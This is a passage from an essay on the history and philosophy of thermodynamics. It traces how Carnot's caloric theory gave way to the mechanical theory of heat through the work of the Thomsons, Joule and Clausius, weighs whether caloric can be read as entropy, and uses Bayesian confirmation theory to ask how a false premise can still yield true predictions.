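James did not attempt the experiment, which he thought would require very delicate apparatus. His brother, William Thomson, carried it out a year later. *The Effect of Pressure in Lowering the Freezing-Point of Water experimentally demonstrated* (1850) describes his thermometer, which was filled with ether because ether expands eight or nine times as much as mercury for the same warming. The thermometer had a range of about 3°F, and each division on its tube marked about 1/71 of a degree. A sealed glass tube around the thermometer kept the pressure from squeezing the bulb and causing a false reading.

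Thomson lowered the thermometer into a strong glass vessel full of ice and water, then forced a piston down with a screw. The column of ether fell at once and rose again when he released the pressure. He then made two careful measurements.

| Added pressure (atmospheres) | Predicted lowering (°F) | Measured lowering (°F) |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| 16.8 | 0.227 | 0.232 |

The agreement is closer than Thomson's instruments could guarantee. In a letter to Michael Faraday of 10 January 1850, he attributed the close match partly to chance, and he repeated this in print. In a letter of 14 January, he allowed for an error of up to a tenth in an earlier measurement at 19 atmospheres. Even with an error that large, the experiment confirmed that the effect exists, has the predicted direction and is about the predicted size.

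The historian of science Keith Hutchison discusses this case in *No Miracle after All*, a chapter in a 2021 collection on scientific realism edited by Timothy Lyons and Peter Vickers. Some philosophers hold that it would be a miracle if a theory predicted new phenomena correctly without being at least partly true. The Thomsons predicted a new phenomenon from a theory with a false axiom, but Hutchison's title indicates that he does not consider their success a miracle.

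The false axiom did no damage to the calculation because the ice engine converts very little of its heat into work. With one added atmosphere, the engine takes in 4,925 units of heat and does 184 foot-pounds of work, which is equivalent to 0.13 of a unit. James assumed that the colder lake receives all 4,925 units, but it receives about 4,924.87. His result is an instance of Carnot's equation for very small temperature differences, which holds whether or not heat is conserved.

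James Thomson knew he was relying on a doubtful assumption. In a footnote to the third step of his cycle, he wrote that it raised difficult questions about whether work can create or destroy heat, but that for the time being he would follow the "almost universally adopted supposition of the perfect conservation of heat".

### Joule's experiments and Thomson's hesitation

The questions came from James Joule's experiments in Manchester. In 1843 Joule announced that forcing water through narrow tubes warms it. He found that the work of lowering 770 pounds by one foot produces enough heat to warm a pound of water by 1°F (the modern figure is 778 pounds). He also generated heat by turning an electric machine near a magnet, and found that the same amount of work always produced the same amount of heat.

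If friction creates heat, heat is not conserved. Joule argued in 1845 that physicists should therefore give up Carnot's axiom. The historian C. W. Smith dates the exchange of ideas between Joule and William Thomson from 1847, but in 1849 Thomson was still unwilling to follow Joule.

Thomson had two main reasons. One was that Joule had shown work turning into heat, whereas an engine would have to turn heat into work. Thomson knew of no process in which a body absorbs heat without either becoming warmer or changing its condition, as ice does when it melts. He had made this point to Joule, who replied in July 1847 that an electric current passing from bismuth to antimony cools the junction between them. Joule took this as a case of heat turning into the force of the current.

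Thomson's other reason concerned the conduction of heat. When heat flows through an iron bar from a furnace to a bucket of cold water, it does no work, although an engine between the furnace and the bucket could have used the same heat to raise a weight. Thomson asked what had become of that work. He was convinced that "no energy can be destroyed", but could find nothing in the bar or the water to account for the missing work. He hoped that further experiments would explain this, and warned that anyone who gave up Carnot's axiom would meet "innumerable other difficulties".

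The point about engines was a fair description of the evidence. In 1851, after changing his mind, Thomson still admitted that nobody had shown by experiment that heat disappears in an engine. He calculated that a perfect engine working between 30 °C and 0 °C would use up about a tenth of its heat, and thought someone should measure the loss.

Thomson's puzzle about conduction assumed that the work an engine could have done must still exist somewhere as energy. But if heat is itself a form of energy, all the energy that leaves the furnace arrives in the water, though an engine can no longer get that work from it. By 1851 Thomson had accepted this and described such energy as "wasted", but not annihilated.

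### Carnot's private notes

In the 1824 footnote where he defended the conservation of heat, Carnot also admitted that "several experimental facts appear nearly inexplicable in the actual state of this theory" (Thomson's translation).

Carnot went much further in notes that his brother Hippolyte published in 1878. He concluded that heat is motive power that has changed its form, and that nature neither creates nor destroys motive power. He estimated that producing one unit of work (1,000 kilograms raised one metre) destroys 2.70 kilocalories of heat, which makes a kilocalorie equal to 370 kilograms raised one metre. The modern figure is 427, so his estimate was about 13 per cent too low. He also planned experiments on the heat of friction, including one that involved stirring water in a barrel.

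Carnot saw that this new view created a problem for his own theory. He asked why an engine that works by consuming heat could not simply consume the heat of a warm body, without needing a cold one. His notes contain no answer. They stayed unpublished for almost half a century, so they had no influence on the physicists who found one.

### What the old proof no longer ruled out

Carnot had proved his limit by imagining a supposedly better engine, A, driving a reversible engine, B, backwards. A gets 30 units of work from 100 units of heat, and B gets 25. If Joule is right, and heat and work are measured in the same units, A gives the cold body only 70 units of heat, because the other 30 have become work. When B runs backwards, it draws 75 units of heat from the cold body, adds 25 units of work and delivers 100 units of heat to the hot body.

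| | Heat gained by the hot body | Heat gained by the cold body | Work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, forwards | −100 | 70 | 30 |
| B, backwards | 100 | −75 | −25 |
| Total | 0 | −5 | 5 |

The extra 5 units of work come from the cold body's heat. Energy is conserved, so engine A can no longer be ruled out on the grounds that work cannot be created. William Thomson wrote in 1851 that Carnot's original demonstration "utterly fails", but he added that its conclusion could still be true.

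William Thomson and Rudolf Clausius each concluded that another kind of process is also impossible. In *On the Dynamical Theory of Heat* (1851), Thomson proposed that no lifeless machine can get work from matter by cooling it below the temperature of the coldest objects around it. The pair of engines in the table would do this, since the hot body neither gains nor loses heat and everything else nearby could be as warm as it is. Thomson noted that such machines, if possible, could run on the heat of the sea or the ground until the whole earth was cold.

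Clausius had published his own repair a year earlier, in *On the Moving Force of Heat* (1850). He matched the two engines by work instead of by the heat they exchange with the hot body. To use all 30 units of A's work, B must be a fifth larger than before.

| | Heat gained by the hot body | Heat gained by the cold body | Work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, forwards | −100 | 70 | 30 |
| B, a fifth larger, backwards | 120 | −90 | −30 |
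| Total | 20 | −20 | 0 |

The only result is that 20 units of heat have moved from the cold body to the hot one. Clausius objected that heat everywhere tends to even out differences of temperature. His principle, as Thomson later quoted it, is that no machine can carry heat from a colder body to a hotter one without outside help. A refrigerator moves heat in this direction, but it needs a supply of work.

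Thomson remarked that each of these principles follows from the other. If a machine could break Thomson's principle by getting 5 units of work from the cold body alone, friction could turn that work into heat in the hot body. Heat would then have passed from cold to hot without help, which breaks Clausius's principle. If a machine could instead break Clausius's principle by carrying 100 units of heat from the cold body to the hot one without help, engine B could use those 100 units to do 25 units of work and return the other 75 to the cold body. Together, the machine and the engine would have got 25 units of work just by cooling the cold body, which breaks Thomson's principle.

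Either principle, together with the conservation of energy, proves Carnot's limit. Both principles rest on experience, as did the ban on perpetual motion. The structure of the proof hardly changed, and Thomson described the reasoning as strictly analogous to Carnot's.

Clausius had explained that so little had to change because Joule's principle conflicts only with Carnot's addition that "no heat is lost". An engine can consume part of its heat and pass on the rest. Thomson had treated Joule's principle and Carnot's theory as rivals. He readily acknowledged that Clausius was the first to establish the limit from correct principles, but said he had found his own proof early in 1851, before he knew of Clausius's.

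James Thomson's argument about ice needs the same repair. He had said that if pressure did not lower the freezing point, the expanding ice would do work without using anything up. But if heat can turn into work, that work could have come from the heat of the lake, and energy would be conserved. William's new principle rules this out, because the machine would be getting work from the lake's heat while everything around it was at the same temperature. James's 1849 conclusion was therefore correct, but his argument for it was incomplete until 1851.

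### The value of Carnot's function

Carnot could only estimate μ from experiments, one temperature at a time. The conservation of energy made it possible to find a formula for μ.

Clausius considered a gas that expands at constant temperature. He assumed that its particles do not attract one another, so that no heat goes into pulling them apart. All the heat that the gas absorbs must then become work on the piston. If $J$ is the work equivalent of a unit of heat and Λ is the heat absorbed per unit of added volume, this means that

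$$J\Lambda = p$$

Carnot's equation for small differences, which survived the change of theory, states that $\mu\Lambda = \partial p/\partial T$. For an ideal gas at constant volume, pressure is proportional to absolute temperature, so $\partial p/\partial T = p/T$. Dividing one equation by the other gives

$$\mu = \frac{J}{T}$$

Since μ is the same for all substances, a formula found from gases must also hold for steam, ice and everything else.

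Joule had suggested this formula to Thomson in a letter of December 1848, but Thomson was slow to accept it because it disagreed with his table. The figures in *On the Dynamical Theory of Heat* give an average μ of 4.90 foot-pounds between 0 and 10 °C, while Joule's formula gives 5.00. Between 200 and 210 °C they give 3.23 and the formula gives 2.91, a difference of 11 per cent.

Thomson's table was wrong at high temperatures. Nobody had measured the density of hot, compressed steam, so he had assumed that it obeys the ideal gas law, which gives too low a density. Clausius trusted the formula and correctly concluded that the assumed densities were wrong. Thomson thought this required enormous deviations from the gas law, and he saw no reason to think them more probable than the usual assumption. At 230 °C, steam on the point of condensing takes up about 14 per cent less space than the gas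 law predicts.

Thomson later removed the dependence on gases by redefining temperature. In an 1854 part of the same series, he defined the ratio of two absolute temperatures as the ratio of the heat that a reversible engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. On this scale μ equals $J/T$ exactly, and experiments need only establish how closely an ordinary gas thermometer follows it. Thomson and Joule put the freezing point of water at 273.7 degrees above absolute zero; the modern value is 273.15. This definition would have been useless under the caloric theory, because an engine would give out as much heat as it took in and every ratio would be 1.

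### The efficiency of an ideal engine

The limit on the work of a real engine follows from the equation that the previous section gave for a long chain of reversible engines, $J\,dQ = \mu\,Q\,dT$, where $Q$ is the heat that reaches the engine at temperature $T$. Thomson derived it in *On the Dynamical Theory of Heat*. Replacing μ by $J/T$ gives

$$\frac{dQ}{Q} = \frac{dT}{T}$$

The heat therefore shrinks in the same proportion as the temperature. If the chain takes in $Q_1$ at $T_1$ and gives out $Q_2$ at $T_2$, then

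$$\frac{Q_2}{Q_1} = \frac{T_2}{T_1}$$

What does not change from one end of the chain to the other is $Q/T$, the quantity from which Clausius later developed the idea of entropy. The heat that has disappeared, $Q_1 - Q_2$, has become work, so the fraction of the original heat that an ideal engine turns into work is

$$1 - \frac{T_2}{T_1}$$

Engine B's figure of 25 per cent comes from this formula, with temperatures of 400 and 300 kelvin. The formula also explains why an engine needs a cold body, a question Carnot raised in his notes. An engine could turn all its heat into work only if $T_2$ were absolute zero.

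### Which results changed

Thomson reviewed the conclusions that he and others had drawn from Carnot's theory. He found that everything that depends only on the equation for small temperature differences "still holds", and he gave his brother's paper on the freezing point as an example.

Estimates for working engines did change. In 1849 Thomson had rated the Cornish pumping engine at Fowey Consols by its performance in 1845. Under Carnot's theory, an engine working between 140 and 30 °C could do at most 440 foot-pounds of work per unit of heat, and the Fowey Consols engine had achieved 57.5 per cent of this. The new theory lowered the limit to 377 foot-pounds, so the same performance was 67 per cent of the maximum, which left less room for improvement than engineers had thought.

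In at least one case the new theory reversed a prediction. Saturated steam is steam on the point of condensing. Clausius asked how much heat it takes to warm a kilogram of it by one degree while compressing it just enough to keep it saturated. If heat is conserved, Regnault's data give 0.305 kilocalories. A positive value means saturated steam that expands without gaining or losing heat ends up too hot to condense.

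Conservation of energy requires subtracting a further term, the latent heat of steam divided by its absolute temperature. At 100 °C this term is 536/373, or 1.44, so the answer becomes 0.305 − 1.44, or about −1.1. The negative value means that expanding steam cools so much that some of it turns to water. William Rankine, a Scottish engineer, reached the same conclusion independently.

Clausius compared the two predictions with measurements that François-Marie de Pambour had made on locomotives. The steam leaving the engine always had the temperature of saturated steam at its pressure, whereas the old theory predicted that it would be noticeably hotter. The measurements could not distinguish a negative value from zero, but they were evidence against 0.305.

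The temperature changes here are as small as in James Thomson's calculation, but the answer depends on a small difference between quantities of heat, as Carnot's law for specific heats does. At 100 °C, the term missing from the caloric theory is almost five times as large as the theory's answer.

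## Whether Carnot's caloric was really entropy

Carnot believed that caloric passes through an engine undiminished. In an ideal engine, this is true of the heat divided by the absolute temperature, which Clausius named entropy in 1865. Some physicists have therefore argued that Carnot's theory was right and that "caloric" was his word for entropy.

### Entropy in a Carnot cycle

When a body at absolute temperature $T$ absorbs a small quantity of heat $dQ$ in a reversible process, its entropy $S$ rises by

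$$dS = \frac{dQ}{T}$$

If the temperature changes along the way, one adds up the contributions. A body that gives out heat loses entropy by the same rule.

Suppose an ideal engine takes 373 joules of heat from a body at 373 kelvin (100 °C) and gives 273 joules to a body at 273 kelvin (0 °C). The hot body loses 373/373, or 1 joule per kelvin, of entropy, and the cold body gains 273/273, which is also 1. The two adiabatic steps of the cycle involve no heat and so move no entropy. The remaining 100 joules of heat have become work, and this equals the entropy multiplied by the drop in temperature:

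$$W = S\,(T_1 - T_2) = 1 \times 100$$

Falling water likewise does work equal to its weight times the height of the fall. Carnot's comparison is therefore exact for an ideal engine if entropy takes the place of the water.

If a metal bar joins the two bodies instead, all 373 joules reach the cold body and none become work. The hot body loses the same heat and entropy as before, but the cold body gains more of both.

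| | Heat reaching the cold body (J) | Entropy reaching the cold body (J/K) | Work (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal engine | 273 | 1 | 100 |
| Metal bar | 373 | 1.37 | 0 |

The engine turns 100 joules of heat into work without changing the total entropy. The bar passes on all the heat it receives and creates 0.37 joules per kelvin of entropy, the same amount that friction would create by turning the engine's work into heat in the cold body.

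Entropy is also a state function, as calorists thought heat was. The first section described two ways to double the volume of a mole of air at 300 kelvin, one of which takes twice as much heat as the other. On either route, the air gains 20.2 joules per kelvin of entropy while it warms at constant pressure and loses 14.4 while it cools at constant volume, for a net gain of 5.8.

### The case for reading caloric as entropy

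The best-known defence of Carnot along these lines is Callendar's (1910) presidential address to the Physical Society of London, *The Caloric Theory of Heat and Carnot's Principle*. Callendar called entropy "merely caloric under another name" and thought physicists had abandoned the caloric theory too hastily. In his view, its only defect was the unspoken assumption that a calorimeter measures caloric, when it measures the energy that caloric has because of its temperature.

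Callendar thought that physicists who measure heat only in joules make the same mistake as an electrician who measures everything in kilowatt-hours. The electrician would know the cost of a supply but would have no separate measures of charge and voltage. Callendar proposed a unit of caloric, the carnot, which is the amount that does one joule of work for each degree it falls in an ideal engine. This amount is equal to an entropy of one joule per kelvin.

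With this unit, Callendar calculated how much caloric is exchanged when steam condenses at 100 °C on one side of a metal partition and melts ice at 0 °C on the other. A gram of steam gives up about 6 carnots and melts about 6.8 grams of ice. Each gram of ice takes up 1.2 carnots, which makes about 8.2 in all. Callendar accepted that conduction had created the difference, and he amended the old law of conservation to allow for it. In his version, the caloric in a system can increase, but it can decrease only if heat leaves the system.

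The amended law gives a short proof of Carnot's limit. Engine A, from the earlier sections, supposedly gets 30 units of work from 100 units of heat between 400 and 300 kelvin. The heat it takes in carries 100/400 = 0.25 units of entropy. If A cannot destroy entropy, it must pass on at least 0.25 units, which at 300 kelvin requires at least 75 units of heat. But 75 units of heat and 30 of work add up to 105 units, more than A took in. So A would create energy, which is close to the absurdity that Carnot himself used.

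Callendar went further and claimed that Carnot's original proof needed no correction. He argued that an engine that ran without fuel would be absurd even if it got its energy by cooling the sea. Thomson agreed but had to state this as a new principle.

Callendar's best example is saturated steam, where Clausius's theory had reversed a prediction of the caloric theory. One can warm a kilogram of water by a degree and then boil it, or boil it first and then warm the steam by a degree while keeping it saturated. Both routes end in the same state, so a calorist expects them to absorb the same caloric. If caloric is heat, the specific heat $h$ of saturated steam at 100 °C is the specific heat of water plus the change per degree in the latent heat $L$:

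$$h = 1 + \frac{dL}{dT} = 1 - 0.70 = 0.30$$

This is the wrong answer that Clausius attributed to the old theory. If caloric is entropy, the same reasoning applies to each quantity of heat divided by its temperature:

$$\frac{h}{T} = \frac{1}{T} + \frac{d}{dT}\left(\frac{L}{T}\right)$$

Multiplying by $T$ gives

$$h = 1 + \frac{dL}{dT} - \frac{L}{T} = 1 - 0.70 - 1.45 = -1.15$$

The negative sign is correct. The term that Clausius had to add comes from dividing the latent heat by a changing temperature. So the calorist's comparison of two routes was good reasoning about a quantity that depends only on a body's state, but it went wrong because the numbers it used were quantities of heat.

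Meyn (2024), in *A Contemporary View on Carnot's Réflexions*, follows Callendar's reading and uses it to teach engineering students why a power station must give off waste heat, which they often suppose a clever enough designer could eliminate. Meyn explains that the entropy that enters the engine has to come out again, however cool the steam becomes, just as all the water that enters a waterwheel has to leave it. The station therefore needs huge cooling towers even though the steam leaves a modern turbine at only about 35 °C.

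Meyn accepts the objection that entropy can be created and caloric cannot, but replies that it is irrelevant to Carnot's engine. Carnot set aside every direct flow of heat between bodies at different temperatures, and without such flows or friction nothing creates entropy. This is a good reply for the four steps of the cycle, but it does not cover what Carnot wrote about other flows of heat, where caloric and entropy differ.

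### What Carnot meant by caloric

Carnot said in a footnote that he used "quantity of caloric" and "quantity of heat" interchangeably, that a calorimeter measures both, and that readers could find the details in elementary textbooks. A calorimeter of the kind he meant gives a higher reading for 373 joules than for 273 joules, whatever the temperatures, so if caloric is what it measures, caloric is not entropy.

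His description of the steam engine supports the same conclusion. He thought the engine warmed the condenser water as much as the furnace would have done directly. The table above shows that this is false whether caloric means heat or entropy. The cold body receives 373 joules of heat and 1.37 joules per kelvin of entropy by direct conduction, but only 273 joules and 1 joule per kelvin through an ideal engine.

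Replacing "caloric" with "entropy" makes another of Carnot's true statements false. Erlichson (1999), in *Sadi Carnot, 'Founder of the Second Law of Thermodynamics'*, quotes his conclusion that "the fall of caloric produces more motive power at inferior than at superior temperatures". This is true of heat, as an earlier section showed, but one joule per kelvin of entropy does 50 joules of work whether it falls from 100 to 50 °C or from 50 to 0 °C. If Carnot had meant entropy, he would have been wrong about one of the main questions he set out to answer.

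Truesdell states the objection using the function $f$ in Carnot's formula for work, $W = [f(\theta_1) - f(\theta_2)]\,Q$. For $Q$ to be entropy, $f$ must be proportional to the absolute temperature, so that a unit of caloric does the same work for each degree it falls. Carnot considered this form but leaned towards a logarithm. His own estimates gave him reason to, since the work per degree from a unit of caloric, using steam, came out 14 per cent lower near 100 °C than near 0 °C. The decrease would be zero for entropy and 27 per cent for heat, so his numbers were rough measurements of heat.

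Callendar knew this and blamed Delaroche and Bérard's faulty measurements of the specific heat of air. He argued that with better data, Carnot would have kept the simple form and noticed that a kilocalorie of heat contains less caloric at a higher temperature.

With correct specific heats, Carnot would have concluded that a given amount of caloric produces the same work for each degree it falls, but his figures for steam would still have implied otherwise. He could have resolved the contradiction by deciding either that calorimeters do not measure caloric or that engines consume heat. In his private notes he chose the second. An ideal engine destroys heat but no entropy, so this change moved his concept of heat towards energy.

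Callendar also relied on the wording of Carnot's footnote about conservation. Carnot wrote that when a body returns to its original state, the quantities of heat it has absorbed and given out are "exactly compensated". Callendar took "compensated" to mean that the two quantities need not be equal, and accused Clausius of misquoting the passage. A body restored to its original state does contain as much entropy as before, but Carnot cited calorimeter experiments as confirmation, so he was again talking about heat.

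Erlichson suggests that Carnot foresaw a different modern formula, which gives the work of an ideal engine as $Q_1(T_1 - T_2)/T_1$, where $Q_1$ is the heat taken in. His reason is that Carnot made the work depend on the quantity of caloric and the difference in temperature, and found that the work is greater at low temperatures. Caloric has to be heat in this formula, whereas it has to be entropy in Callendar's. Carnot wrote down neither formula, though both are correct.

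Callendar called the caloric and mechanical theories mathematically equivalent for reversible processes, while Truesdell describes Carnot's theory and Clausius's as "special, mutually exclusive cases" of one general scheme. These judgments are compatible. If $Q$ means the heat that a calorimeter measures, the theories predict different amounts given out by an engine. Callendar removes this difference by changing what $Q$ means in one of the theories. His change explains why the waterfall picture works so well, since a quantity does fall through an ideal engine as water falls through a mill, but it is not evidence that Carnot had this quantity in mind.

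### One word for two quantities

Lunn's *The Measurement of Heat and the Scope of Carnot's Principle* (1919) describes Carnot's position better. Lunn agreed with Callendar that most of Carnot's propositions are correct if caloric means entropy, and thought that Carnot's one important error was to put heat data into them. But he also pointed out that "quantity of heat" was a vague notion that physicists later divided into two, much as they had divided "quantity of motion" into momentum and kinetic energy.

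Lunn illustrated the split with a balloon of air rising through water, in which the air's mass stands for heat energy, its volume for entropy and its pressure for absolute temperature. A sealed balloon keeps its air but swells as the pressure falls, while one that leaks at the right rate loses air but keeps its volume. Whether the amount of gas has stayed the same depends on whether "amount" means mass or volume.

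Black's experiments show why caloric could not have been entropy in every case. When he mixed hot mercury with cooler water, the water gained about 4 per cent more entropy than the mercury lost. A calorist who meant entropy would have had to say that mixing creates caloric. Calorists needed a quantity that is neither created by mixing nor used up in an engine, and no quantity has both properties.

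Carnot's law that air needs more caloric per degree the thinner it is is false whether caloric means heat or entropy. The heat that air needs per degree at constant volume hardly depends on its density, so the entropy, which is that heat divided by the absolute temperature, hardly depends on it either. Meikle's rule that the specific heat at constant volume is inversely proportional to the absolute temperature is correct for entropy, although he took it to be a rule about heat.

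The words physicists chose after 1850 have affected how large the change of theory looks. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, asks what we might now be saying if physicists had kept the word "caloric". Philosophers often treat caloric as a clear example of something later science discarded. Myrvold argues that dropping a word can hide continuity between theories, and that keeping one can hide radical change.

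The physics would be the same whether "caloric" meant entropy or energy. If physicists had followed Callendar and used the word for entropy, textbooks might now say that every body contains a definite amount of caloric, that Carnot discovered how it produces work by falling to a lower temperature, and that later experiments showed friction creating more of it. If they had used it for energy, textbooks would praise Black's measurements and correct Carnot for thinking that an engine gives out all the caloric it takes in.

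They did keep the word "heat", although by the modern definition a body does not contain any. Meyn finds that many students start to think thermodynamics is absurd at this point, because they still use the word much as Carnot did.

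## How a false premise can yield a true conclusion

By "caloric" Carnot meant heat, and heat is not conserved, so he reached a true conclusion from a false premise. Logic allows this, as a two-line argument shows:

> All whales are fish, and all fish are mammals.
>
> Therefore all whales are mammals.

Both premises are false, yet the argument is valid and its conclusion is true. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, but a true conclusion doesn't show whether the premises are true. Logicians call the mistake of inferring the premises from the conclusion "affirming the consequent".

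Scientists still count a correct prediction in a theory's favour. This is usually reasonable, because most false theories would have given a wrong answer. It is less reasonable when a false theory could easily reach the right answer, as in at least five cases from the history of caloric.

### Five ways to be right

The conclusion may not depend on the false premise, as with Laplace's formula for the speed of sound. Truesdell points out that the forces between Laplace's particles of caloric cancel out of every formula Laplace gives for the effects of heat. In Truesdell's view, Laplace showed only that one can imagine particles that agree with the formulas, and did not derive the formulas from them. A valid argument stays valid when an unneeded premise is added, so the formula was proved equally well with or without the fluid.

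A false premise can also be nearly true in the range where someone uses it. Carnot's rule for adding up the work of a chain of engines depends on the conservation of heat, but between 10 °C and 0 °C an ideal engine uses up so little of its heat that the rule overestimates the work by less than 2 per cent. How nearly true the premise must be depends on the question, since an even smaller loss of heat was enough to invalidate Carnot's law for specific heats.

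The two-engine proof fails without the premise that heat is conserved, and that premise is not even approximately true when the temperatures are far apart, a case the proof has to cover. The conclusion survived because a true premise could replace the false one. According to Truesdell, Carnot had to rule out an engine that does work and leaves both the hot body and the cold body with the heat they started with. Once Clausius and Thomson accepted that heat can turn into work, they had to rule out more than that, so nobody could have found their principles just by removing the false part of Carnot's proof.

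Vickers (2017), in *Understanding the selective realist defence against the PMI*, argues that a claim can contribute to a derivation without deserving belief. Conservation of heat in the two-engine proof fits that description well.

Laplace got a value of 1.5 for γ, the ratio of the specific heats of air, from two errors that offset each other. He made a false assumption about the heat in a gas, and he used Delaroche and Bérard's faulty comparison of dense air with thin air. His method gives a speed of sound within 3 per cent of the measured one only if the heat ratio from that comparison is between about 1.238 and 1.268. Delaroche and Bérard's ratio of 1.24 is barely inside this range, and the correct ratio, 1.36, is far outside it.

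James Thomson's prediction about ice also benefited from two errors that cancelled, but either one alone would have changed his answer by only about 4 per cent.

The fifth way is selection, which affects which results people remember, not how they were derived. Textbooks still teach Laplace's speed of sound and Carnot's limit. They leave out Carnot's impossible estimate for coal and the false laws for specific heats that both men derived. A reader who knows caloric only through its surviving results will think it was a very successful theory.

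Suppose a false theory gives the right answer one time in ten, and physicists use it for twenty separate derivations. The chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88 per cent. If later books keep only the successes, the theory will seem never to have failed. Two successes, such as Laplace's formula and Carnot's proof, are therefore weak evidence for the theory when nobody has counted the failures, although this does not explain why those two succeeded.

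### What a success does to the probabilities

Probability theory gives a more exact account of how much credit a false premise can pick up. Take two claims:

- A: sound is adiabatic, meaning that practically no heat escapes during a vibration.
- C: heat is a conserved fluid.

Let E be the finding that sound travels about a fifth faster than Newton's formula predicts. Suppose a physicist who has not yet heard of E gives A and C a probability of 0.5 each and treats them as independent. The physicist expects E with a probability of 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if A is false, whether or not heat is a fluid.

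The overall probability of E is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, which is 0.5. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of a claim is its old probability, multiplied by the probability of E if the claim is true and divided by the overall probability of E:

$$P(A \mid E) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5} = 0.9$$

$$P(A \text{ and } C \mid E) = \frac{0.25 \times 0.9}{0.5} = 0.45$$

$$P(C \mid E) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5} = 0.5$$

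The finding raises the probability of "A and C" from 0.25 to 0.45, but the total probability of C stays at 0.5 because "C without A" falls from 0.25 to 0.05. "A without C" also rises to 0.45, so the finding gives equal support to the view of a physicist who accepted adiabatic sound but rejected the fluid.

Suppose instead that the physicist thinks sound is more likely to be adiabatic if the fluid exists, and gives A a probability of 0.8 if C is true and 0.2 if C is false. Everything else stays the same.

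| Claim | Unrelated: before | Unrelated: after | Linked: before | Linked: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sound is adiabatic) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C (heat is a conserved fluid) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| A and C together | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

In the linked case, the probability of C rises to 0.74 even though C is false and the physicist reasons correctly. The whole increase comes from the physicist's belief that sound would probably not be adiabatic if heat were something other than caloric. More timings of cannon fire could not raise the probability much further, because even complete certainty about A would leave it at 0.8.

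It is hard to say which set of numbers better fits a physicist of 1816, but the unrelated numbers seem closer to what the argument justified. A is a claim about how slowly heat spreads through air, and nothing about a self-repelling fluid suggests that it should spread slowly. Still, a calorist might well have thought that Laplace's success favoured the fluid, because calorists could readily explain why compressed air warms and their opponents had no developed theory.

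### Irrelevant conjunctions

On a simple view of how evidence supports theories, evidence confirms any hypothesis that entails it. But if a hypothesis H entails the evidence, so does H combined with any other claim X, so the evidence confirms the combination however silly X is. Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction, or the tacking paradox.

Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, treat the problem with probabilities. They call X an irrelevant conjunct if adding it to H does not change the probability of the evidence:

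$$P(E \mid H \text{ and } X) = P(E \mid H)$$

If E raises the probability of H, it also raises that of "H and X". The pair usually gets less support than H alone, though this depends on how one measures support. The figures below use the unrelated case, with A as H and C as X.

| Measure of support | A alone | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after E minus probability before | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Probability of E if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false | 9 | 2.5 |
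| Probability after E divided by probability before | 1.8 | 1.8 |

On the last measure, adding the fluid costs nothing. Fitelson prefers the middle one, on which it costs a great deal.

Hawthorne and Fitelson's definition also covers the linked case, because there too the fluid affects the speed of sound only through A. So an "irrelevant" conjunct can still gain support from the evidence. In their coin example, H is that the coin is fair, E is that the first toss lands heads, and X is that the second toss does. Once we know whether the coin is fair, learning the second result doesn't change the probability of heads on the first toss, although the coin's fairness does affect the probability of heads on the second. An earlier definition of Fitelson's also required X to be independent of H, which would have excluded the linked case.

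*Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction* objects that this solution fails on some measures and only softens the conflict with intuition. *Irrelevant Conjunction* extends the problem to evidence that counts against a hypothesis. With the unrelated numbers, if sound had turned out to travel at Newton's speed, A would have fallen by 0.4 but "A and C" by only 0.2, so attaching the fluid to the failed hypothesis would have made the failure look smaller.

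The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo makes a more basic criticism in *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)* (2013). Her example is the bending of starlight by the sun, which supports Einstein's general theory of relativity. By the definitions above, it also supports the theory joined to the claim that the water released from the Fukushima nuclear plant is safe. Following the philosopher Clark Glymour, Mayo finds little comfort in the fact that the starlight does not support the claim about the water when that claim is taken alone.

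Fitelson rejects the principle that evidence for a theory is evidence for whatever the theory implies. The probabilities in the caloric example show that he is right, because E raises the probability of "A and C" without raising that of C, even though "A and C" implies C. Adding the principle would also make the trouble worse, since evidence for any claim would then support every claim compatible with it. Evidence for relativity, for example, would support "Relativity is true and the water is safe", and would therefore support the claim that the water is safe.

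Mayo thinks these measures leave out whether anyone has tested the claim. Karl Popper had required a sincere attempt to refute a hypothesis before a success could count for it, but he never defined this precisely. Mayo requires that a test had a good chance of refuting the claim if it was false. By that standard, the starlight is no evidence for the pair, because nobody investigated the water.

The academicians who timed cannon fire in 1738 were not testing whether heat is a fluid either. In the unrelated case, E has a probability of 0.5 whether or not the fluid exists, so the measurement could not have exposed a mistake about it. Mayo and Fitelson agree that the evidence does not support caloric, and disagree only about whether to say that it "confirms" the pair. Mayo's objection to that word seems right in practice, because people describe theories as wholes, and someone who reads that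 "the caloric theory correctly predicted the speed of sound" can easily conclude that caloric must exist.

### Four tests of a premise

A correct result does not show which premises it depended on, but one can examine each premise separately. *No Refuge for Realism* argues that philosophers who say the false parts of old theories did not contribute to their success need a way to identify those parts in advance. A physicist in 1824 could have tried four tests.

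One can test whether a result depends on a premise by removing the premise and trying to derive the result again. This was possible for Laplace's formula in 1824, and it would have shown that the formula depends on neither the fluid nor its conservation, although Poisson had removed only the particles. The same test would have shown that Carnot's proof required conservation.

Neither result would have shown whether heat is conserved, because a premise can be true even if a proof doesn't need it, and Carnot's proof needed a false one. Failing to find a derivation without a premise also doesn't prove that the premise is necessary, as Poisson's case shows.

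Another test is to replace the premise with a rival and see whether the result survives. The obvious rival to caloric was the theory that heat is motion and that an engine uses some of it up. Whewell remarked that Laplace's hypothesis depends entirely on heat being a material and is inconsistent with any theory of heat as vibration. Yet Laplace's formula holds on either view. In 1852 Rankine derived it from a theory in which heat is the whirling of molecules, and thought this a notable achievement. But the formula required neither his molecules nor Laplace's fluid, and Truesdell replies that Rankine had shown only that his molecules were consistent with the ordinary measurements of heat.

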